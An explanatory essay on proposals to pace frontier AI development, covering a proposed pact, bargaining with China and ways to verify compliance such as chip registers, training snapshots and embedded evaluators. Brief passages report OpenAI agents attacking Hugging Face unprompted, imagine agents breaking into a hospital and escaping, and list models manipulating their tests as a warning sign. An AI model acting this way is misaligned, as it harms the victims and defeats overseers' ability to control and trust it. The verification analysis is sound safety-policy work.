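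The size thresholds address much of this. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would fall outside Anthropic's framework. Among the companies it covers, the waiting period would hurt the leader most, because the leader would be holding back the best new model. Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint. They can't withdraw a model after release, so regulators would have reason to be stricter with them, and Anthropic would gain from that whether or not the rule was justified.

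The international half of the pact favours American companies more clearly. Foreign members would get reliable supplies of Nvidia chips and perhaps of American models, and would find it harder to buy Chinese alternatives. Europe and Japan could reasonably ask for something in return, such as chips for their own developers on equal terms. O'Keefe wants procedures to restrain the most powerful members, and Amodei's outline includes none.

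Others object to companies setting their own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. It has since done so and now also has shareholders to satisfy. Even OpenAI, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, says that no single company should decide the pace.

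Amodei accepts this in his November essay, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Under his principles, the authorities can block a model. Mowshowitz likes the principles but doubts that they would bind a company determined to get around them. He says that Anthropic has already written one safety document to satisfy California's law and kept another for its real decisions. A regulator would need enough expertise to notice such evasion, and would probably have to hire many of its experts from the companies.

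Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think slowing down is not enough and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states could build such AI first. This argument is weaker against a ban that China also accepted. He would then have to rely on his other claims, that the benefits are large and that companies can build AI safely.

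Beijing objects that the pact would divide the world. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times calling Amodei's September plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Export controls have already largely divided the world, and if the pact published its standards, outsiders would at least know how to join. But the June essay also describes the coalition as a way to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments, and it makes safeguards against repression a condition of membership. China would find limits on its own surveillance harder to accept than rules against AI-designed viruses, which it could adopt without changing how it governs.

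## Extending the pact to China

China is the only country outside the proposed pact that would have much chance of overtaking American companies if they agreed to slow down. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei described four kinds of agreement that democracies might reach with China and other authoritarian governments. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, lists them from easiest to hardest.

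### A ban on narrow dangerous uses

Governments could start by banning a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as using it to produce biological weapons or letting customers do so. Both the United States and China would gain, because a virus released by terrorists could spread to either country. Neither would give up a weapon it is allowed to have, since both belong to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing such weapons.

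Developers would bear most of the burden. American companies already filter questions about dangerous viruses, but most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. If the ban covered any model that could help make a weapon once someone had altered it, China might have to stop releasing its best models openly. China would give up almost nothing under a ban that covered only what developers do themselves, but that ban would prevent much less.

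Such a narrow agreement has a precedent. In November 2024, according to The Korea Times, Washington and Beijing agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. They were probably able to agree because neither wanted AI to make those decisions anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded a secret weapons programme after signing it.

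### Shared testing before release

The next level is an agreement to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body. HK01's *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車* adds that the tests would cover alignment, meaning whether a model reliably pursues the aims its developers intended.

The United States would get a warning about a dangerous Chinese model before anyone could download it. China would get some assurance about American models and a say in standards that foreign customers may come to expect.

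In return, each government would have to let a rival learn what its companies' models can do. A test result showing that a model can break into a bank's computers is also military intelligence. The test questions are also sensitive, because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains information about building one. The two countries would therefore probably each run their own tests using an agreed method and exchange some of the results.

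Chinese developers would also release models somewhat more slowly. But since 2023 China has required companies to submit many public chatbots for a security assessment. These assessments deal largely with political and other content, so Beijing would be adding tests to an existing system.

### A speed limit on recursive self-improvement

It would be harder to agree on a limit to how fast AI systems may improve their successors. Amodei compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. He says that countries would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

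The leader would probably give up more than that suggests. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and AI lets it do research ten times as fast as humans alone. That lead equals 60 months of progress at human speed. If a treaty limits both countries to twice human speed, the same lead equals only 12 months. This gives Washington a reason to hesitate and Beijing a reason to sign, because the limit stops a small American lead from becoming a very large one.

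According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the limit would also have to bind both countries. Waiting periods for American companies alone could use up their lead, which Amodei estimated in November was rarely more than six to 12 months.

The missile treaties are a less reassuring precedent than Amodei suggests. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, and both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. Similarly, if a treaty limited only research by AI systems, countries could put more effort into larger training runs or faster chips. Satellites could count missile launchers, but The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

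### A full pause

At the highest level, governments would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development or stop it for a time. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei considers such an agreement "unlikely". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz interprets Amodei's November argument against stopping as applying to a pause without China, and wants him to say whether he would support one that included everybody.

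People often confuse a mutual pause with a unilateral one. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing an agreement with China and the other keeps replying that China would win if the United States paused alone.

A joint pause would give both countries time to study the models they have. The United States would give up most of the benefit of its larger stock of chips, and its companies would lose the revenue that investors expect from better models. China would have to stop while it was behind, but it could spend the pause building chip factories, so the gap in compute might be much smaller when development resumed. A long pause could therefore benefit China more than the United States unless the agreement also limited chip production.

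### The bargaining problem in numbers

A simple example shows why two countries might fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both. Suppose building the most powerful AI first is worth 100 points to either country, and each would lose 100 points in an AI catastrophe. Each country can pace its development or race.

If both make the same choice, the United States has an 80% chance of getting there first and China 20%. If only China races, its chance rises to 60%. If only the United States races, China's chance falls to 5%. The risk of catastrophe is zero if both pace, 20% if one races and 25% if both do. A country's score is then

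score = 100 × (chance of winning) − 100 × (chance of catastrophe).

The table gives the American score first and the Chinese score second:

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States paces** | 80, 20 | 20, 40 |
| **United States races** | 75, −15 | 55, −5 |

The United States and China each score higher if both slow down than if both race. The United States would keep to an agreement if China did, because racing would lower its score from 80 to 75. But if the United States slowed down, China would score 40 by racing and only 20 by slowing down too. China also does better by racing if the United States races. The United States can foresee that China will race, so it races as well, and the United States scores 55 and China −5.

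More trust would not solve this problem, because China would gain by racing even if it were certain that the United States would keep its word. An agreement has to make racing less attractive to China or restraint more attractive.

### What would make both countries pace

A preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, analyses this kind of race more generally. According to The New Indian Express, its results depend on the gap between the countries, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. The harm from losing control can exceed the value of winning.

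The preprint distinguishes four outcomes. The example above can produce all of them if only the cost of a catastrophe changes, though these numbers are illustrations and don't come from the preprint:

| Outcome | What the countries do | Cost of catastrophe to the US | Cost of catastrophe to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | 100 | 100 |
| Trust | Each would pace if it were sure that the other would | 100 | 250 |
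| Safe Harmony | Both pace | 100 | 350 |
| Subversion | The US paces and China races | 900 | 100 |

In Trust, China scores 20 if it paces alongside the United States and 10 if it races, so it prefers to pace. But if the United States races, China does slightly better by racing (−42.5) than by pacing (−45). Each country's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and inspections could show whether the other is pacing or racing. In Preemption, inspections would only confirm that both were racing.

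The New Indian Express calls Amodei's essay a "Subversion document" because Amodei assumes that China will keep racing and asks the United States to block it with export controls. The newspaper reports that in the preprint, Subversion ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when its chip supply falls. The table matches the first part of this finding. If the harm to China from a catastrophe rises from 100 to 250 while the United States is pacing, China prefers to pace too.

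This makes evidence about accidents valuable in the negotiations. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Detailed records of that incident might persuade Chinese officials more than a speech about risk would, and sharing them would have little downside. But Beijing would have reason to distrust evidence from American companies that want China to slow down, so Chinese researchers would need to reproduce the behaviour on their own models.

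A larger prize has the opposite effect. If winning were worth 200 points, the United States would score 160 by pacing alongside China and 170 by racing, so it would want to break the agreement too. Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins therefore makes a deal harder to justify on either side. A deal is easier to justify if the prize is in doubt. If there were only a 40% chance that it existed, China would gain an expected 16 points by racing against a United States that had slowed, but lose 20 from the added risk.

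Whether chip controls help depends on which of China's chances they reduce. Suppose the original costs still apply, and tighter controls cut China's chance of winning to 10% when both countries make the same choice, 25% when only China races, and 3% when only the United States does. If the United States paces, China then scores 10 by pacing and 5 by racing, so the controls have moved the countries from Preemption to Trust.

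But suppose China can still distil American models and catch up with a leader that slows down. The controls might then cut China's chance to 1% if both countries pace, but only to 41% if it races alone. Racing would still raise China's score by 20 points, and pacing would be worth almost nothing to it. Nobody has measured how much a chip shortage reduces a follower's chance of overtaking a leader that has slowed, so neither this example nor the preprint shows whether the controls would help.

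### The objection to permanent second place

Amodei proposes restricting China first and negotiating once the American lead is wider. HK01 reports that he hopes to widen it over the next three to five years. If China then refused to join, the restrictions would protect the pact better than any of the other strategies could.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that this would not win China over, because China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In their example, a joint slowdown fixes China's chance of winning at 20%, and every increase in the American lead reduces what China would get by signing.

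Countries have accepted second place before, at least for a while. In 1922 Japan agreed to limit its battleship fleet to three-fifths the size of the American or British one. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. By the 1930s Japan was demanding equality, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. China might accept a similar bargain if it had an end date and the United States gave up something valuable.

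A very large American lead could also be dangerous before any deal. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Amodei says China would be more willing to negotiate. But China might instead steal model weights, sabotage data centres or pressure Taiwan, where the leading chips are made, before the advantage became permanent.

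His language adds to the difficulty. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". Falcucci would stress what both countries stand to lose. The wording probably matters less than the chip controls, but a softer tone has no downside, and hostile rhetoric makes it harder for American politicians to defend a compromise at home.

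Amodei's plan also relies on a wide lead to make the United States generous, but a government that expects to win easily sees little reason to slow down with its rival. According to CBS News, Trump said at the September summit that the country was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and took this as a reason to share less.

### Threatening to throttle China

Goldstein and Salib want the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI development unless China agrees to a mutual deal to pace. In their example, China gains 20 points by racing while the United States paces, so a penalty of more than 20 points for racing would make China prefer to pace.

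The penalty has to depend on what China does. If the United States takes 21 points from China whatever China chooses, China scores −1 by pacing and 19 by racing, so it still races. Most American chip controls have no condition that China could meet by slowing its AI development, so they give it no reason to do so, though they may still slow it down.

To use the existing controls as leverage, Washington would have to say which ones it would relax and what China would have to do first. It could also threaten new controls, such as ending maintenance of the chipmaking machines already in China. China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earths in response to American tariffs. Carrying out the threat would then hurt both countries, so Beijing might doubt that Washington would go through with it. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump put off tougher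 chip limits before the November summit because he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there".

Throttling alone doesn't answer Goldstein and Salib's objection, because it makes racing less attractive to China without improving China's position if it paces. The deal's terms would also have to be mutual, for example by setting the same limits for American and Chinese models.

### Offering chips as a reward

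The United States could reward China for pacing instead. In the example, the United States scores 80 if both pace and 55 if both race, so it could give up as much as 25 points to get a deal. China needs a little more than 20. The bargain is possible but leaves little room for error.

Chips are an awkward reward because they also help China compete in the AI race. If China received a million advanced chips and then left the agreement, it would be more likely to overtake the United States than before. Beijing may also value the chips at less than their full price, since it has already restricted purchases of the H200 to protect its own chipmakers.

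Rented chips would work better, because American or allied operators could cut off the service if China broke the agreement, and China would have no chips to keep. BIS could approve large rentals for Chinese developers that accept shared testing. This would defeat much of the purpose of the November 2026 rule, but it would give China a benefit it would lose by leaving the pact.

Head Topics reports that Trump suggested in a Fox News interview that the United States could sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when better ones exist. Selling them without conditions would give away one of the few things the United States could exchange for a slowdown.

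### Starting with an agreement between the United States and China

Amodei would form a coalition of democracies first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China from the beginning. Under its draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, prohibit research towards AI far more capable than people, and move large groups of chips into monitored data centres. People could continue to use existing models.

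The limit would ban even a training run the size of DeepSeek's for V3, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024. American companies would give up much more, since they have more chips and were planning larger training runs.

This bargain deals with China's second place better than Amodei's plan does, because China would help write the rules and would have the same limits as the United States. American companies would still have better models when the treaty took effect, but they could no longer extend their lead by using their extra chips to train larger ones.

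The difficulty is persuading either government to want the treaty. In the example, it suits countries that put the loss from a catastrophe at 350 or more, and neither government acts as if it puts the loss that high. The MIRI paper acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Other democracies might also object to rules written by Washington and Beijing, though they would be safer if the rules worked.

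The order of negotiations matters even for a less ambitious deal. If democracies settle the terms first, China would have to accept them or stay out. If the United States and China settle them first, China would have no exclusive group to resent, but Washington would have to relax some restrictions before its allies had agreed to anything. A small bilateral agreement on biological weapons would avoid most of this problem, because it wouldn't require either side to give up much leverage.

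### Agreeing when to brake

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the countries agree on warning signs rather than a permanent speed for AI development. The signs could include a rapid rise in the research that AI does by itself, models' attempts to manipulate their tests, progress towards dangerous biological or hacking skills, and unusual jumps in chip use. When an agreed sign appeared, developers would have to slow or pause specified work before the dangerous ability arrived.

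Wagman accepts that inspectors could never catch every violation. She wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the sensible choice. Finance offers some precedent. The Financial Action Task Force, where Wagman chaired the risk group, publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Both the United States and China are members of the task force.

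Under her proposal, the treaty wouldn't rank the countries, so China wouldn't have to formally accept second place. The leader would usually reach each warning sign first and have to stop while the follower continued. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and needs six months to make a model safe. China would be one month behind when American work resumed. China would then have to stop at the same warning sign, and the American lead would grow back to seven months unless China needed less time to make its model safe.

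Under this arrangement, China could get ahead by solving the safety problem faster, which Beijing might like and Washington would dislike. American negotiators would probably accept it only if they were confident they could detect a Chinese developer that had passed a warning sign without disclosing it. The countries would also have to define the warning signs precisely, or each would dispute whether its own companies had reached one.

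### What Beijing says it wants

China objected to Amodei's plan within days. On 14 September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that AI concerned the well-being of all humanity, and that spreading "threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global governance and serve nobody's interests (World Journal's *美大佬喊「AI煞車」*).

State media were harsher. Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook" for AI, a phrase that Alberto mistakenly attributes to Xi. According to The Insider, a Russian news site citing The Washington Post, Global Times also called the American companies' actions hypocritical and short-sighted. The Insider also describes an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who wrote that some countries used talk of national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology. Chen said Beijing had responded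 to American chip controls by developing its own processors.

Not all Chinese commentators dismissed the risk. Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, said that Amodei's proposal reflected a real increase in danger but also his continuing hostility to China. According to World Journal, Hu thought a slowdown could both control the risk and hold back a competitor. That is a fair description of the plan, since Amodei openly wants to do both.

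China has also made its own proposals for governing AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, says all countries should have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their political system. It opposes exclusive groups and unilateral measures that obstruct other countries' development, and calls for risk-based testing and continued human control of AI. In July 2025, China published an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai.

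These documents allow for a ban on dangerous uses and for shared testing, but they conflict directly with chip controls and with a coalition that admits countries according to their politics. A speed limit with equal terms might be compatible with them. But they don't commit China to accepting one, and China could also cite an equal right to develop AI as a reason to refuse any limit until it has caught up.

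Beijing responded the same way to the November 2026 rule on rented chips. The Commerce Ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. Chipmakers and defence companies use these minerals, so China could retaliate by letting the suspension lapse, without mentioning AI.

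### What the 2026 summits agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed on their main AI measures in Washington. The White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. China's one-page statement also promised a mechanism for AI incidents and a dialogue, CBS News reports.

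The channel is meant to help calm serious incidents, but InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date. The announcement also left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. For example, if American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by accident, the channel could help Washington explain that it had not ordered an attack, but nothing in the announcement would require it to explain how the agents had escaped.

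The agreement falls short of even the first of Amodei's levels, because it bans nothing. Trump also ruled out the higher levels for now. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that, while it was ahead, he would "rather not integrate" with China.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added very little on AI. According to the Chinese readout, the two sides promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

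The White House had not published its own account when the first reports appeared. In his public remarks, Trump talked about farmers, trade and Iran, and told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Neither his opening remarks nor the Chinese readout mentioned AI chips, although the November rule took effect that day.

Both governments seem to want to keep the relationship calm while they compete over chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. George Chen, a consultant quoted in the article, expects them to start with easier matters such as farm trade. On AI, the easiest next step would be to define which incidents the channel covers, since neither country would have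 to slow down or give up chips.

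## Verifying that members and China comply

Any country that slows its AI development will want to know whether the others have slowed down too. Inspectors have to find out how many AI chips exist, where they are, what they are computing, and whether any have been hidden. Nearly every proposal starts with the chips because inspectors can count them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the owners of large clusters declare their chips and what they use them for. Inspectors would check that the declared work happened as described and followed the rules. They would also look for undeclared work at known data centres, and for undeclared data centres. Anyone cheating only has to get past the weakest of these checks, so strengthening the others does little good.

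Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that rules about what data centres compute could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort. A year later, IFP was still recommending that national AI institutes work together to build the technical capacity for verification.

### A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose a country that has agreed to slow down secretly runs 10,000 H100s for 180 days, or about 1.56 × 10⁷ seconds. At 40% utilisation they perform

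10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 1.56 × 10⁷ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is about three times what GPT-4 took to train. The cluster would take under three days to pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. It needs 1,250 servers, which draw about 12.5 megawatts, or roughly 14 with cooling. At four servers to a rack, they take up a little over 310 racks, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

A country could move chips out of a declared data centre, buy smuggled chips that inspectors don't know about, or leave the declared chips in place and lie about what they are used for.

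### Registers and supply-chain counts

A register would record each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location from the day it left the factory. Inspectors could compare it with TSMC's production records, Nvidia's sales records and records of who bought high-bandwidth memory. Sellers already hold much of this information. Chinese-made chips would be harder to count because outsiders would need records from Huawei's suppliers, which would reveal how many working chips the factories get from each wafer.

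Random checks would make it risky to move chips off the register. If China had 2.8 million H100s on it and 10,000 were missing, each serial number picked at random would have a 0.36% chance of belonging to a missing chip. For a 90% chance of picking at least one, inspectors would need to ask for

ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0036) ≈ 640 chips.

A small team could do that. But chips also break, and owners lose track of them. If one chip in 200 were missing for innocent reasons, the sample would include about three such chips and only two from the secret cluster. Owners would therefore have to keep broken chips and produce them on request.

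A register can't help with chips that were never on it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have brought enough chips into China for 66 clusters of this size. An amnesty for chips declared by a deadline might get some of them registered. A register that left out gaming cards would also miss a lot of computing power. Harack and colleagues point out that the most powerful cards are nearly as capable as AI chips.

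The register reveals little beyond the locations of data centres, which an enemy could use as a target list. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Satellites and electricity

Satellites can spot a data centre of several hundred megawatts while it is still under construction, without the host country's permission. A 14-megawatt cluster is much harder to spot. China's average electricity use is more than 1,100 gigawatts, about 80,000 times what the cluster would draw. A large aluminium smelter can use 500 megawatts, so a cluster on its grounds would add less than 3% to its load. Infrared images would show waste heat at the smelter with or without the cluster.

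Baker and colleagues treat satellites as a supplement because a government can build data centres underground, underwater or inside another kind of facility. Hiding one still takes extra money and more contractors, any of whom might talk. Splitting the chips among smaller sites would make them harder to see but would slow training somewhat. Grid records could narrow the search, but the suspected government holds them.

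### Visiting the sites

Inspectors at a data centre can compare serial numbers, trace cables and question staff. This requires no new technology, but inspectors must know where the data centre is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, checks facilities during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

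Inspectors would need the right to demand entry to undeclared sites on suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes this right, but no member used it in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection publicly accuses another government, and it looks foolish if inspectors find no violation.

Visits also expose secrets, including how a company arranges and protects its hardware. Armies and intelligence agencies use AI too, so governments would want to keep foreigners out of some sites. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can visit the data centres without seeing the equipment.

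### Slowing the links between chips

Governments could also stop a data centre from training large models, while letting it serve customers, by limiting how fast its racks of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together have to combine their corrections before each update. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, that means exchanging about 2 terabytes. A rack of 32 chips, each with a 400-gigabit link, can send this in just over a second. If the rack had only a single 1-gigabit cable, sending it would take about four and a half hours. Customers would hardly notice the limit, because sending 10,000 people ten tokens a second each takes only about 3 megabits a second.

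*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers unplugging the cables between racks or capping their capacity with simple devices. An inspector can see an unplugged cable without learning anything about the model. The method doesn't cover secret sites, and developers can adapt to it. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers trained small models on groups of chips that exchanged results 500 times less often than usual. Models also learn by attempting tasks repeatedly, and that work is mostly inference, which can run in isolated racks.

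Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that each rack was only serving customers. The proposal calls for at least one further safeguard: accounting for more than 95% of the chips' computation, wiping their memory every few minutes, or re-running enough outputs to leave less than 0.01% of the capacity for hidden messages. Memory wipes would erase a half-trained model, and the limit on hidden messages would stop racks from passing each other training updates disguised as ordinary text. According to the proposal, no known prototype reaches any of these levels.

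### Re-running recorded training

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to find out what a chip has been training. At random moments, on average once every ten days, the chip would save a copy of the part of the model in its memory, along with a short fingerprint of that copy, called a hash. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.

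Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask for the matching records. They would then re-run parts of the training to check whether it produced the saved copies. Training is close to deterministic, so it should be very hard to invent a false training history that produces the same billions of numbers.

In simplified form, the number of chips to inspect is

s = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (k/C)(1 − e^(−fT))),

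where p is the desired chance of detection, k the number of chips in the forbidden run, C the number on the register, f the snapshots per day and T the days of records. For 10,000 chips out of 2.8 million and 30 days of records, a 90% chance of detection takes about 680 inspections. That is hardly more than the 640 needed to discover missing chips, and it would also catch chips that had never left their declared site.

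Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could check ten million chips worldwide for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors at the time. But the number of inspections needed grows with the number of chips, and American production alone adds millions of chips a year.

The fingerprints reveal nothing about a model, but re-running its training requires the model and the data, which developers would not give to a rival. The scheme also isn't ready, because many older chips lack the necessary security features, repeated runs don't match exactly, and the software that takes the snapshots would have to distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling.

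### Hardware that reports or limits its use

Some AI chips can already sign a record of the program they ran. They can also run an agreed test on a model without showing the model to the tester or the test questions to the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software.

Verification is harder with a government that is trying to cheat than with a company cooperating in a pilot. The government holds the chip and can take it apart. Baker and colleagues report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's relevant security technologies. Many hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Washington would also have to trust chips designed by Huawei, and Beijing would have to trust chips designed by Nvidia.

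Devices separate from the chips avoid some of these problems. Power meters and taps on network cables can be simple enough for both countries to design together, and each could dismantle a random sample to look for hidden functions. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months to develop, while new features inside chips would take years to spread. Precise monitoring could still require one device per chip, or millions in all.

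The devices measure a chip's activity only from the outside, so their estimates have a margin of error. If the operator of a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s secretly used 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, devices that measured the centre's total computation to within 10% could miss it.

To protect trade secrets, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard. A developer would send its model and records there in encrypted form, with digital fingerprints to show that they matched what its own chips had run. Only a short result, such as pass or fail, would leave the building.

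Chips could also block forbidden work, or slow down unless they regularly received a new permit. This could disable even a cluster that inspectors never found, but whoever issued the permits could shut down another country's data centres. One compromise would let each country issue its own permits while inspectors monitored how many it issued.

### Informants and intelligence

A large training run involves many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529. Electricians, builders and suppliers also know about the data centre. An agreement could give these people regular private meetings with inspectors, rewards for reporting violations, and access to their employer's declarations so they could spot a lie.

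Governments could set up interviews quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work. An engineer in a secret Chinese programme would risk prison by disclosing it, and the government could pick a small, loyal team. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will need to know about such a programme. Interviews can also reveal trade secrets, so the parties would have to agree on a narrow set of questions.

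Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other government's permission. The IAEA has often learned of violations from them, and in 2009 the American, British and French governments revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. But an agency may be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source, and after the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, other countries would have good reason to ask for that evidence.

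### Which methods would find the cluster

| Method | Chips taken from a declared site | Smuggled chips at a secret site | Declared chips doing secret work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register with random checks | Very likely | No | No |
| Satellites and electricity | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| Site inspections | With a tip-off | With a tip-off | Possibly |
| Training snapshots | Very likely, as missing chips | No | Very likely, once developed |
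| Power meters and network taps | No | No | If precise enough |
| Informants and intelligence | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

The hardest case is smuggled chips at a secret site, where inspectors depend mostly on people. If satellites had a 10% chance of finding the site, informants 30% and foreign intelligence 40%, and these chances were independent, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 62%. These figures are guesses, and the combined chance would be lower if the methods tended to fail together, as they probably would, because a government that is good at silencing informants is probably good at catching spies too.

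The United States and China could start with a joint exercise in which each hides a small cluster from a team of the other's inspectors. The results could replace guesses about whether inspectors can find hidden clusters with evidence. American and Soviet scientists ran a joint exercise in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo draws on the nuclear precedent to argue that verification technology could let both countries slow down without naive trust.

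### Evaluators inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators would have a much easier job than inspectors searching for a secret site, because they would already be inside the company. In his September essay, Amodei proposed giving them ongoing access like that of employees. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

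For example, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off training its next model. An evaluator could confirm this in an afternoon from the company's records of what its chips are running, while an outsider would have to rely on Amodei's word.

According to Amodei, evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised in September to admit them too (Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*). But Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi in December that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators could therefore miss a violation in the files a company withholds.

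Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. The New Indian Express objects that a bank examiner works for the supervisor, while the AI company invites and contracts its own evaluators and keeps a "narrow" power to redact what they write. An evaluator who depends on the company for access has some reason not to offend it.

Anthropic would face no specific legal penalty for dismissing its evaluators, though it would break a public promise, and perhaps a contract, and suffer some embarrassment. The White House accord is unenforceable too. A law requiring evaluators, as Amodei proposes, would change this, especially if a regulator appointed them and could stop a training run when a company denied them access.

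### Admitting a rival's inspectors

Evaluators chosen by Anthropic wouldn't reassure Beijing. Wagman writes that such evaluators solve the problem inside the company but not between rival countries.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would work beside staff and could read, but not change, internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. They could also have AI systems search this material for violations. Companies already collect most of it, so the scheme needs no new devices.

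One objection is that Chinese inspectors would learn how Claude is trained. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal these secrets. This is only partly convincing, because theft is uncertain and often incomplete, while an inspector with access to the code could study all of it and ask the engineers what it means. A government that restricts chips and distillation to preserve a lead of several months is unlikely to give away its training methods. The plan makes more sense if both governments have become frightened enough to care less about the lead.

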